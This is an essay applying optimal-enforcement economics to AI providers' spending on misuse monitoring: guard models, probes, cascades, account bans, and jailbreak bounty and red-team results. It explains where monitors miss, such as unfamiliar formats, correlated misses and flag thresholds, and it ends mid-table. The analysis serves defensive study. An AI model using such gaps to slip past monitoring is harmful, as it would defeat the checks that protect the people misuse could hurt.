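# How Much Compute to Spend Monitoring AI Outputs: An Optimal Enforcement Analysis

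## Guard models, account bans and the idea of an enforcement budget

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large AI models through chat applications and through a programming interface (API) that lets other firms build a model into their own software. Each company publishes rules that prohibit uses such as fraud, malicious code and weapons development. To enforce them, the companies run guard models, which are separate models or classifiers that read an AI system's inputs or outputs and flag or block those that break a policy. Users who break the rules seriously or repeatedly can lose their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026; Anthropic's figure for the previous six months was 1.45 million. Both totals include accounts opened from unsupported countries and breaches of ordinary terms of service,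 so they are a poor measure of dangerous misuse.

Guard models need compute, meaning time on the specialized chips that also run the main model. A provider that uses more compute for monitoring has less to sell, or must buy more chips. Economists have studied similar choices for decades, such as how many inspectors a tax authority should hire.

### One request, from refusal to ban

Suppose, as an illustration, that a user asks a chatbot to write a program that steals saved passwords from other people's computers.

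The first safeguard is the main model's own training. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, to recognize and decline attempts to produce malicious code (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). A refusal uses about as much compute as any other short answer, and many harmful requests presumably end there. But training alone works poorly against people who try hard to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to defeat safety training. Claude stopped 14% of them on its own and over 95% with guard models. These results explain why providers added another layer, but they don't show how well today's layers work on ordinary traffic, because the model tested is long out of date and the prompts were all attacks.

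The guard models work during the conversation. At Anthropic they are mostly versions of Claude that engineers have prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation, and several can run at once. A natural unit for them is the exchange, which is one user message and the model's reply. When a guard model flags the password request, the provider's software can add instructions that steer the main model away from a harmful answer, or stop the reply altogether. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, where Anthropic runs classifiers on every user request, a request for malware should fall back to a less capable model. Blocking means stopping a harmful output before the user receives it. A fallback is partial blocking, since the user still gets an answer, but not from the strongest model.

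Blocking one reply leaves the user free to try again, so providers also look at the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff assess a flagged conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. Staff review these cases because automated systems can detect a worrying signal without capturing the user's intent. For example, a computer security teacher and a thief might both ask for the password program. The reviewers may dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation.

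Penalties range from warnings to bans. Anthropic warns users whose prompts seem to break its policy, and for API customers the warnings depend on how much violating traffic the whole account produces. It can also put an entire organization on hold. When OpenAI bans a user, it also bans their other accounts and tries to detect and stop new ones. Both companies hear appeals. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

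Monitoring often has to look beyond a single exchange, because serious offenders usually need many good answers, though the password thief may need only one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals. One espionage group used AI at every stage, from studying its targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A campaign is all the exchanges that one user needs to reach a harmful goal, and many of them can look innocent when read alone. Anthropic began to keep data for 30 days when it launched Fable 5 because, as its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks in different sessions and accounts, which no system can connect if it discards each interaction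 straight after checking it. Anthropic adds that investigators then identify who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved.

Any figure for the chance of detection therefore needs to specify whether it applies to a single exchange or a whole campaign. A guard model that rarely catches any given exchange may still catch most campaigns, provided that it does not miss every exchange for the same reason. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models one offense, in which a competitor trains its own AI system on another company's outputs, and the chance of detection rises with the amount of text the competitor extracts.

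### Why harmless exchanges carry the cost

A guard model is also a neural network, so running it takes computation for every word of the conversation. Anthropic estimates that using a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to filter the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of producing answers by about 25%. The provider has to check every exchange because nobody can tell in advance which ones are harmful.

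As a hypothetical example, if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful and each check costs a hundredth of a cent, the provider spends a dollar on checks for every harmful exchange, and more than a dollar for each one it catches, because the guard model misses some. If misuse is ten times rarer, each catch costs ten times as much with the same guard model. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the company says it must limit compute overhead, among other things.

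The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade for biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers send only the content related to those subjects to Safety Reasoner, a slower model that reasons through a written policy before it decides. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that the user does not have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if the model finds unsafe content. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reuses calculations the main model made while producing its answer.

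A cascade reduces the compute spent checking each harmless exchange but does not eliminate it. Where misuse is rare, much of the work in the more compute-intensive second stage may also go to harmless exchanges, because even a small error rate produces many false flags across a huge volume of harmless traffic.

Enforcement also harms innocent users through false positives, and measures of compute spending don't include that harm. A false positive is a harmless exchange or innocent user that the provider flags, blocks or bans. Fable 5's biology safeguards at first caught everyday questions, such as how to interpret a lab result or understand a symptom, and users who asked them could get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August 2026 cut these biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing.

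### The provider as enforcer

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed analyzing crime as a calculation. As *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarizes his idea, a rational offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the penalty. An enforcer can deter offenses by raising either the chance of getting caught or the penalty. The paper applies this idea to training AI models, but it applies at least as naturally to the people who use them. Tax enforcement is a familiar parallel.

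| Tax enforcement | AI service |
|---|---|
| Tax authority | Provider |
| Inspector | Guard model, with human reviewers behind it |
| Taxpayer who might cheat | User who might misuse the model |
| Audit rate: the share of returns that inspectors examine closely | Share of exchanges or accounts that get a closer, costlier check |
| Chance that the authority discovers a given fraud | Detection probability: the chance that the provider detects a violation and attributes it to an account |
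| Fine | Penalty: whatever the user loses through a ban, in money or its equivalent |
| Inspection budget | Monitoring budget: what the provider spends on detection, here mostly compute |

The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, which gives the average loss a would-be offender faces. Deterrence prevents violations by making people fear that loss. A ban can also reduce harm from people who are not deterred, because a banned user can no longer use the service. Criminologists call this incapacitation, and it lasts until the user regains access. The money, time and risk needed to regain access make up the account's replacement cost. If it is low, the ban is a mild and brief penalty.

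### Where the analogy strains

Tax authorities discover much fraud after the fact and fight it mainly with fines, whereas a guard model can stop a harmful reply. Monitoring compute may therefore be worth buying even if it deters nobody. This also weakens the case for a classic way to save money on enforcement, which is to inspect rarely and punish heavily. Heavier penalties can make up for fewer inspections when the aim is deterrence, but they can't block a harmful reply that no guard model has checked.

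The audit rate also means something different here, because tax inspectors open only a small share of returns, whereas a provider can screen every exchange. The provider instead has to limit how thoroughly it checks each one, including how large a model rereads it, how much of the account's history the check covers, and whether a person looks at it. Some business customers, however, insist that the provider keep none of their data, which prevents it from comparing exchanges over weeks. Anthropic lets these customers store the records in their own cloud accounts. It still runs the automated inspection, but sends any flags to the customer's staff for review. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, its maker can't inspect any of their exchanges.

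A larger difficulty is that the enforcer is a private firm. It writes the rules, judges the cases and hears the appeals, and it loses revenue whenever it bans a paying customer. Banks may be a closer comparison than tax authorities, since they are also private firms that monitor their own customers. But US law specifies which records banks must keep and which transactions they must report. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) found that AI providers had legal ways to report critical threats to the authorities but no clear obligation to do so.

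The rules may also protect the firm's own business. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards silently moved some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model, which the company disclosed in a 319-page safety document. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that after researchers protested, Anthropic apologized within days and made the switch visible. The company kept the restriction, citing national security and its terms of service, which prohibit customers from using Claude to create competing AI systems. The secrecy was a problem for deterrence as well as fairness, because a hidden downgrade can withhold an answer but cannot discourage a user who never learns of it.

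A provider can ban users from its own service but cannot fine or imprison them, and de Mello Barreto points out that malicious users can migrate to other models after a ban. Because of this displacement, in which misuse moves to another account, provider or downloadable model, a ban can appear successful in the provider's records but do little to reduce misuse overall. A ban could also harm a legitimate customer. Anthropic's investigators found extortionists who had attacked other organizations for roughly three weeks with an AI access key stolen from one of their victims. Disabling that key would deprive the thieves only of access they never paid for, and it would interrupt the customer's service.

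### The question at the margin

A provider that wanted to balance the benefits of monitoring against its drawbacks would keep adding compute as long as the next unit prevented enough harm to justify both its cost and the extra false positives. It would then stop, even though some misuse remained. It would judge each addition separately, because a crude filter over all traffic might stop a great deal of harm for very little money, while a tenth rereading of the same doubtful conversation might stop almost none.

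Published figures do not show where that point lies. Anthropic puts the added compute of its newer classifier system at about 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some launches. Anthropic's figure is relative to the main model's compute, whereas OpenAI's is a share of a total that includes the monitoring. Measured on Anthropic's basis, OpenAI's 16% becomes about 19%, which makes the gap slightly wider.

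Differences in coverage probably matter more. Anthropic's 1% covers only one system, built mainly to guard against attempts to extract dangerous knowledge about weapons, and excludes the rest of the company's monitoring. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner also checks images and video as the main model generates them. The 16% is also a peak from 2025, and OpenAI often begins a launch with strict policies and relatively large amounts of checking, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. Neither figure comes with an estimate of the harm that the compute prevented, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether either company has spent too much or too little.

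A provider can adjust when it releases a model as well as how much compute it uses for monitoring. If today's guard models miss too much at any affordable level of spending, the provider can hold the main model back until better guard models exist. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

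## The optimal level of detection spending

Economists who study law enforcement have a formula for how much an enforcer should spend on detection. It grew out of Gary Becker's 1968 article and applies to an enforcer that wants the best outcome for society as a whole, which a private AI company may not want. The formula covers only deterrence, so any harm that a guard model prevents by blocking a reply is an additional benefit.

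### Becker's social loss

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article, added up everything that society loses through crime and enforcement, and looked for the policy that makes the total as small as possible:

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offenses and D is the net damage they do, which Becker defined as the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. C is the cost of catching and convicting people, which rises with the detection probability p and the number of offenses. The last term is the cost of punishment. A fraction p of offenses ends in a penalty f, and b converts the offender's loss into a loss for society. For a fine, b is about zero because someone else receives what the offender pays. For imprisonment, b is above one because the prisoner suffers and taxpayers fund the prison.

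Raising the chance of detection, p, requires more police, but raising the fine, f, does not. If the enforcer halves p and doubles f, the expected penalty pf stays the same. Offenders who care only about pf then commit just as many offenses, and the enforcer saves money. Becker thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries punished convicted criminals harshly while catching rather few of them.

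### The best fine

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, put the problem in a form that is easier to solve. Each person has one chance to commit an act that does harm h to others. The act brings the person a gain g, which varies across the population. An offender pays a fine f with probability p, and p depends on the enforcer's budget e. More money buys more detection, but each extra dollar buys less than the one before. A person offends if the gain exceeds the expected penalty:

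g > pf

For AI misuse, the act corresponds to a campaign, and p is the detection probability per campaign.

Social welfare is the sum of (g − h) over everyone who offends, minus the budget:

W = ∫ (g − h) z(g) dg − e, where the integral runs over all gains above p(e)f

The function z(g) describes how common each size of gain is. The fine determines who offends, but it does not count as a cost because it only moves money from one person to another.

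If the enforcer's budget is fixed, and with it the probability of detection p, the ideal fine is the harm h divided by p. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people offend only when they gain more than others lose. For example, if a campaign does $1,000 of harm and the provider has a 10% chance of detecting it, the ideal fine is $10,000. If the only penalty is a ban that costs the user $50, the expected penalty is $5, and everyone who expects to gain more than that goes ahead.

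An enforcer that can choose both the detection probability p and the fine f does best with the largest fine it can collect, which Polinsky and Shavell call w and set equal to the offender's wealth. Their proof uses Becker's argument that a higher fine can replace some detection. A 10% chance of a $10,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $100,000 fine both have an expected cost of $1,000 to the offender, but the 1% chance costs the enforcer less to provide. As long as the fine is below w, the enforcer can save money by raising the fine and reducing detection so that the expected fine stays the same. For an AI provider, w is what the user loses from a ban, which is usually much less than the user's wealth.

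In practice, few enforcers set fines as high as they could. Polinsky and Shavell note that US tax authorities audited 1.7% of individual returns in 1995 and typically added a penalty of only 20% to the unpaid tax. They conclude that governments could often raise fines and inspect less without weakening deterrence, but they give reasons for keeping some fines moderate.

A single detection effort often covers many offenses. A police officer at the roadside sees people litter as well as speed. The enforcer has to set the detection probability p high enough for the most harmful acts, whose fines are already at the limit, and the same p then applies to minor acts. For a minor act that does harm h, a fine of h/p is enough, and this is well below the limit. Similarly, staff who review a flagged account's history for malware may also find spam.

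Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives another reason not to impose the maximum penalty for every violation. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars might as well steal five thousand. A provider that permanently bans people for every violation likewise removes their incentive to stop at a lesser offense, which economists call marginal deterrence. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (1991), Polinsky and Shavell add that when offenders' wealth varies, the optimal fine is generally less than the wealth of the richest offenders.

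### The best budget

With the fine at its limit w, the enforcer has only the budget left to choose. Polinsky and Shavell show that the best budget satisfies

[h − p(e)w] × dZ(p(e)w)/de = 1

Z(x) is the share of people whose gain is x or less, so Z(pw) is the share that the expected penalty deters. One more dollar of spending deters an additional share dZ/de = z(pw) × w × p′(e). Here p′(e) is the increase in detection probability from that dollar, and multiplying it by w gives the increase in expected penalty. The term z(pw) measures how many people have gains close to the current expected penalty and might therefore change their minds. If any of these three factors is near zero, more spending deters almost nobody.

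The bracket is the benefit of deterring one more person. Someone who is just on the point of offending has a gain almost exactly equal to pw. If the person stays honest, society avoids the harm h and forgoes the gain pw. The 1 on the right is the dollar itself. (The population is scaled to one, so e is the budget per potential offender.)

The bracket must therefore be positive. At the best budget, the expected penalty is less than the harm, and some people offend even though they gain less than others lose. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, were the first to prove this result, which economists call optimal underdeterrence.

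Suppose the expected penalty equals the harm, $1,000, and the enforcer cuts its budget until the expected penalty is $990. The people who now start to offend gain between $990 and $1,000, so society loses about $5 on each. If the enforcer cuts half as much, about half as many people start to offend, and society loses about $2.50 on each. Halving the cut therefore reduces the total loss to about a quarter, but reduces the saving only to about half. If the cut is small enough, the saving must exceed the loss.

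Polinsky and Shavell's footnotes to the 1984 proof contain two exceptions, and both could apply to AI misuse. First, if the cost of enforcement rises with the number of offenders, reducing detection may lead to so many more offenders that it saves nothing. Second, if nobody's gain is as large as the harm, it may be best to deter everyone. This is presumably true of a campaign to build a biological weapon. To deter everyone, the provider would need an expected penalty larger than the biggest gain any offender hopes for, and a ban is unlikely to be enough.

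### When a bigger penalty justifies more detection

The condition becomes easier to use if every gain between zero and some maximum G is equally common. The share of people deterred is then pw/G, one more dollar deters an additional share wp′(e)/G, and the condition turns into

p′(e) = G/[w(h − pw)]

The left side is the additional detection that the next dollar buys, which falls as the budget grows. The right side is the minimum additional detection needed to make that dollar worth spending. Anything that lowers the right side therefore justifies a larger budget.

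A larger penalty w has two opposite effects on the value of detection. Each percentage point of detection adds more to the expected penalty pw and so deters more people. But because the expected penalty is already higher, the people still undecided have larger gains, and deterring them does less net good. The product w(h − pw) grows with w only while pw is below half of the harm h. A larger feasible penalty therefore justifies more detection when the expected penalty is less than half the harm, and less detection when it is more than half.

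The table continues the illustration, in which each campaign causes $1,000 of harm and gains are spread evenly from zero to $2,000. It shows the effect, per 1,000 potential offenders, of raising detection from 10% to 11% of campaigns.

| Penalty | Expected penalty at 10% detection | Additional campaigns deterred | Harm avoided minus gains forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5 | 0.25 | $249 |
| $500 | $50 | 2.5 | $2,369 |
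| $5,000 | $500 | 25 | $11,875 |
| $8,000 | $800 | 40 | $6,400 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 50 | −$2,500 |

With a $50 ban, deterrence alone would justify spending at most $249 on that percentage point. With a $5,000 penalty, it would justify almost 48 times as much. The last row is negative because its penalty deters people who would gain more than the harm they do.

For deterrence, a provider whose bans are weak should usually spend less on detection, because extra detection deters little when the penalty for being caught is so small. This is counterintuitive, since detecting more violations seems a natural way to make up for weak bans.

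The turning point is at half the harm because gains are assumed to be evenly spread. *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Garoupa, 2000) derives the general turning point, h(1 − ε)/(2 − ε), where h is the harm and ε is the percentage fall in the frequency of gains when their size rises by 1%. Evenly spread gains have an ε of zero, which gives half the harm. If ε is 0.5, the turning point drops to a third of the harm, and if ε is 1 or more, a larger penalty always calls for less detection.

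An AI provider would struggle to measure ε, since it can't see what its users hope to gain. But ε depends on the expected penalty, and for many common distributions it is close to zero when that penalty is only a few dollars. The result for the $50 ban is therefore fairly robust. The main exception would be a population in which very many users stand to gain almost nothing.

Garoupa assumes that the enforcer can see, before any offense, how much someone has to lose. Providers can do this to some extent, because a new free account looks different from that of an established business. In his model, the enforcer should concentrate on people with a moderate amount to lose, because those with almost nothing to lose are not worth catching and those with a great deal to lose can be deterred by a small chance of detection. This would be a bad rule for guard models, since a throwaway account can do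 as much harm as any other. Any reason to check such accounts has to come from blocking harmful outputs.

### Do offenders know the risk?

The model assumes that people know p and f, but Polinsky and Shavell concede that people often don't. Enforcers may keep the chance of detection secret, perhaps hoping that people will overestimate it, and small probabilities are hard to judge anyway.

They fix this by replacing the true values with perceived ones. For a given chance of detection, the ideal fine makes the perceived probability times the perceived fine equal the harm. The argument for maximal fines survives, but the argument for spending on detection gets weaker, because an extra dollar deters people only if it changes what they believe. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an enforcer that raises the chance of detection from 10% to 15%. If the public takes at least a year to notice,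 deterrence may hardly change in the meantime. Similarly, if a provider quietly installs a better guard model, deterrence may hardly change until users notice.

### Risk aversion and risk seeking

A risk-neutral person regards a 1% chance of losing $100,000 as no worse than a certain loss of $1,000. Most people are risk averse and would rather pay the $1,000. The rare, heavy fines Becker argued for deter risk-averse people more easily than risk-neutral ones, but some will offend anyway, and Polinsky and Shavell count the risk they bear as a loss to society. When offenders are risk averse, the best fine is therefore generally below the maximum, and the enforcer has to detect more offenses to achieve the same deterrence.

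*The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) shows that the total effect on detection can be positive or negative. In its examples, each act does one unit of harm and everyone has 12 units of wealth. Nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from the act, and the tenth would gain 1.

When detection is very cheap and people are risk neutral, the enforcer should deter only the nine, with a detection probability of about 0.8%. If people are risk averse, the best probability rises to about 4%, which deters everybody and so leaves nobody at risk of a ruinous fine. When detection is expensive, deterring everybody costs too much. The best probability for risk-averse people is then about 0.6%, lower than the 0.8% for risk-neutral people, and the best fine is 9.84, less than the roughly 11.9 the enforcer could collect.

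How much this matters for bans depends on how much the account is worth to its holder. Few people worry about a small chance of losing an account worth $50, but a company that has built its product on one provider's model might well worry about a small chance of losing access.

Becker suspected that criminals like risk. Judges had long believed that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity, and early statistical studies of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this belief. In Becker's model, this pattern implies that offenders are risk seeking. Risk seekers prefer a rare, heavy penalty to a frequent, light one with the same average, so an enforcer that cuts detection and raises fines in proportion gets more crime. If offenders are risk seeking, the best policy combines a moderate penalty with a real chance of detection.

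However, *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* shows that the inference about gamblers does not hold when offenders forfeit their gains or when their attempts can fail. A caught thief loses the loot as well as paying the fine. Even a risk-neutral thief therefore loses more from a 10% rise in the chance of capture than from a 10% rise in the fine, so a stronger response to certainty does not prove a taste for risk. An AI user is in much the same situation when the provider cuts off their campaign halfway.

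### What enforcement and punishment cost

Friedman explains the appeal of fines in *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*. If the criminal pays a thousand dollars and the legal system collects a thousand dollars, the net cost is zero. In practice, investigating the case and collecting the fine also cost money.

In *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1990) separate fixed enforcement costs, which do not depend on how many people offend, from variable costs, which do. Testing a lake for pollution is a fixed cost, and prosecuting a polluter is a variable one. For an AI provider, the compute that guard models use on harmless traffic is a fixed cost. Staff time, appeals and closer checks of actual violations are variable costs.

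The best fine becomes h/p + k, where h is the harm, p is the probability of detection, and k is the cost of imposing the fine. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the agency detects half of all polluters, and imposing a fine costs $3,000. The fine should therefore be $20,000 plus $3,000, or $23,000. The polluter then expects to pay $11,500, which equals the $10,000 harm plus the expected $1,500 cost of imposing the fine. The fine excludes the cost of testing the lake, because one more polluter does not increase that cost.

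Variable costs have a less predictable effect on detection. They raise the social cost of each offense, which favors more deterrence, but they also raise the cost of each capture, which favors catching fewer people. If they are high enough, the best policy is no enforcement. Even if the enforcer could raise p for free, the best p might be below 100%, because every additional offender caught has to be processed. Cheaper guard-model compute therefore does not automatically justify a higher detection probability, at least where each detection takes staff time.

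A more basic difference between a ban and a fine is that nobody receives anything from a ban. The user loses access and the provider loses a customer, so Becker's b is about one or higher. Polinsky and Shavell analyze penalties of this kind using prison sentences. With risk-neutral offenders, rare and severe punishment is still best, because halving p and doubling the sentence leaves the total time served unchanged. But underdeterrence may no longer be optimal. Deterring people also avoids having to punish them, which can justify deterring even some people whose gains exceed the harm.

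When the penalty is weak, counting banned users' losses can change the result drastically. In the illustration with the $50 ban, raising detection from 10% to 11% of campaigns produces a net benefit of $249 per 1,000 potential offenders, but it also leads to about ten more bans, which cost the banned users about $497. If those losses count, the extra detection does more harm than good, even if it costs the provider nothing. With evenly spread gains and a small penalty, the benefit from deterrence outweighs the losses only if the harm from an offense exceeds the largest gain from one. The calculation leaves out any harm that the bans prevent by shutting offenders out.

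### Whether offenders' gains count

Many readers will object to that $497, and to crediting criminals with their gains at all. Stigler objected early on, asking what evidence there was that society places any value on the pleasure someone takes in murder, rape or arson.

If the enforcer ignores gains, the bracket [h − pw] becomes h. With evenly spread gains, the condition is then p′(e) = G/(wh), and the turning point at one half disappears. A larger penalty then always justifies more detection, until the enforcer deters everyone. But some offenses usually remain because enforcement costs money, as Stigler stressed.

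Leaving out offenders' gains barely changes the benefit of detection when the penalty is weak. The benefit rises from $249 to $250 in the row for the $50 ban, compared with a rise from $6,400 to $40,000 in the $8,000 row. But an enforcer that ignores what offenders gain would presumably also ignore what they lose through a ban. In the $50 case, this removes the $497 of losses, which determines whether deterrence justifies any extra detection.

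Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted?*, reviews the dispute over whether offenders' gains count as social benefits. Those who side with Stigler argue that criminal law expresses a moral judgment, and that society declares an act worthless when it makes the act a crime. Friedman replies that this assumes the conclusion. If benefits to bad people don't count, any rule against bad people is automatically efficient, and economics can no longer help decide which rules are good. Shavell takes a middle position, that society has little reason to count an offender's enjoyment of the victim's suffering but may count a speeding driver's benefit from arriving on time.

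Shavell's distinction applies well to AI services. Someone who uses a chatbot to torment an ex-partner has no gain worth protecting, but a security researcher who breaks a provider's rules to find a flaw in widely used software may have one, and so may the software's users.

Miceli argues that ignoring the gains from breaking a law only makes sense if the law is right, and that deciding whose gains count is a political choice. An AI company can make that choice without having to win elections, unlike a democratic government. Some of its rules also protect its own business, such as Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems. Giving no weight to what users would gain by breaking such a rule assumes that the rule is justified.

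## Detection probability and what more compute buys

The condition for the best budget contains p′(e), the increase in detection probability p from adding one dollar to the monitoring budget e. To use this condition, a provider would have to know how p rises with e. AI companies publish many figures that look like values of p at particular budgets, but most measure something else.

### Four meanings of a detection rate

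Recall on a test set is the share of known harmful examples that a guard model flags. CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor OpenAI built for its o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the figure does not account for users who try again after a block.

A guard model may be much less likely to flag a harmful exchange in real traffic, because real exchanges differ from the examples it learned from. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested guard models that look for requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. One of the simplest missed 14% of attacks in a format included in its training data, but 99% in a format it hadn't been trained on.

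The chance that the provider notices a campaign depends on all the exchanges in it and on what the provider does with the flags. This probability is the p in the enforcement model, as long as the provider can also attribute the campaign to an account. It differs from the share of harm that blocking prevents, because a provider can detect a campaign that has already succeeded.

Identifying the person is harder still. A provider may connect a campaign to an account and ban the account without learning who opened it, and the same person may then come back under another name. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring account bans separately. In its evaluation, a red team tries to get past the safeguards and obtain harmful answers. Instead of banning the testers, the system tells them when it would have banned them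 and adds a delay to their recorded time. A second team works out how long that delay should be by trying to get around the provider's identity checks.

### How small chances add up

Suppose a guard model flags each exchange of a campaign with probability q, and each exchange is an independent trial. It misses one exchange with probability 1 − q and misses all n of them with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

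1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is only 0.1%, a campaign of 100 exchanges has about a 10% chance of producing at least one flag, a campaign of 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The same guard model is almost useless against someone who needs a single answer, because it has only a 0.1% chance of flagging that exchange.

The formula fails when misses are correlated, and they usually will be. A guard model that misses an exchange because it doesn't recognize the subject will probably miss the next one for the same reason. The table below illustrates this with hypothetical campaigns of 1,000 exchanges each, with the average q held at 0.1%.

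| How q varies between campaigns | Campaigns with at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 0.1% in every campaign | 63% |
| 0.2% in half of them, zero in the rest | 43% |
| 1% in one of every ten, zero in the rest | 10% |
| 100% in one of every 1,000, zero in the rest | 0.1% |

Any variation between campaigns lowers the overall chance of detection, because the guard model repeatedly flags the easy campaigns and never flags the hard ones. In the last row, a thousand exchanges give no better chance of detection than one. A provider that knows only its average q therefore knows very little about p.

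Running the same guard model twice won't catch attacks it consistently misses, but adding a different kind of guard model may help. Anthropic compared guard models on about 7,000 red-team exchanges. Two classifiers that read the text gave similar scores, while the scores from a probe, which reads the main model's internal calculations, differed more from theirs. Combining the probe with one text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. This may not hold for every combination. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026) found that monitors agree more as they become good enough to deploy, which leaves less to gain from combining them.

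False flags add up in the same way. If a provider wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, an innocent user with 1,000 exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag. Few providers would want to investigate that many customers. If the provider acts only after three flags, the innocent user's chance of being investigated falls to 1.4%, but the chance of catching a campaign with a q of 0.1% also falls, from 63% to 8%.

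With a three-flag rule, each early increase in q adds more to the chance of an investigation than the one before. As q rises from 0.05% to 0.1%, 0.15% and 0.2%, the share of 1,000-exchange campaigns that trigger an investigation rises from 1.4% to 8%, 19% and 32%. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that each extra dollar buys less detection than the one before. That assumption would be wrong for a provider at the bottom of this range, which might get little deterrence from a small budget and a good deal more from a moderate one.

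### What each kind of guard model costs

As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags a high total as suspicious. The main model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is this weighted sum. Anthropic gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

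Because probes take so little compute, a provider can run one for each kind of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026) describes a stress test with 1,000 probes at once. The main weakness of probes is data unlike what they were trained on. Kramár and colleagues could fix this for very long prompts by training on such prompts, but training then took 22 times as much compute. A different probe design did nearly as well when trained only on short examples.

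A separate classifier reads the text from the beginning, and the compute it needs grows with its size. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes did as well as language-model monitors with around a billion parameters, using orders of magnitude less compute. Larger monitors did better than the probes. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every exchange with a model as capable as the main one could double the cost of the service.

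A reasoning monitor such as OpenAI's Safety Reasoner uses even more compute for its size, because it writes out an argument before giving a verdict.

The cost of a cascade depends on how often the cheap check calls in the expensive one. If the cheap check costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and the cheap check escalates a share α of exchanges, the average cost is

c₁ + αc₂

*StepShield* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Its first stage is a set of fixed text rules that cost essentially nothing, and its second is a language model that costs $0.0003 per step. The rules decide about 74% of steps, so the cascade costs 74% less than sending every step to the language model. The share of steps sent to the language model rises only from 25.1% to 26.9% when the rate of misbehavior rises from 1% to 20%. At the lower rate,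 nearly all the expensive checks must therefore go to harmless steps.

The cascade saves compute but detects less, because the second, more compute-intensive check runs only on exchanges that the first one flags. If each stage catches 90% of the harmful exchanges it receives, the cascade catches only 81%. Designers usually compensate by setting the first stage to flag exchanges on slight evidence of harm. This is practical because a false alarm there only triggers one more check, and the user never notices it.

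### Anthropic's four designs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have the fullest public record of both compute use and protection. They guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which a language model uses to generate the training examples.

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on every question in a set. None of 183 active participants found one in more than 3,000 hours. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much compute, so Anthropic built a lighter version that added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on a set of eight questions. Four got answers to all eight, one with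 a universal jailbreak.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. Anthropic compared four designs:

- The last-generation system used one classifier for the user's message and another for the reply, so neither could interpret the two together.
- The exchange classifier read the reply alongside the message. It cost 50% more because a larger model now had to check the replies.
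- The two-stage cascade put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost of the main one, and escalated about 10% of traffic.
- The production system replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, which escalated about 5.5% of traffic. The final score for an escalated exchange gave 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

| Design | Compute, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
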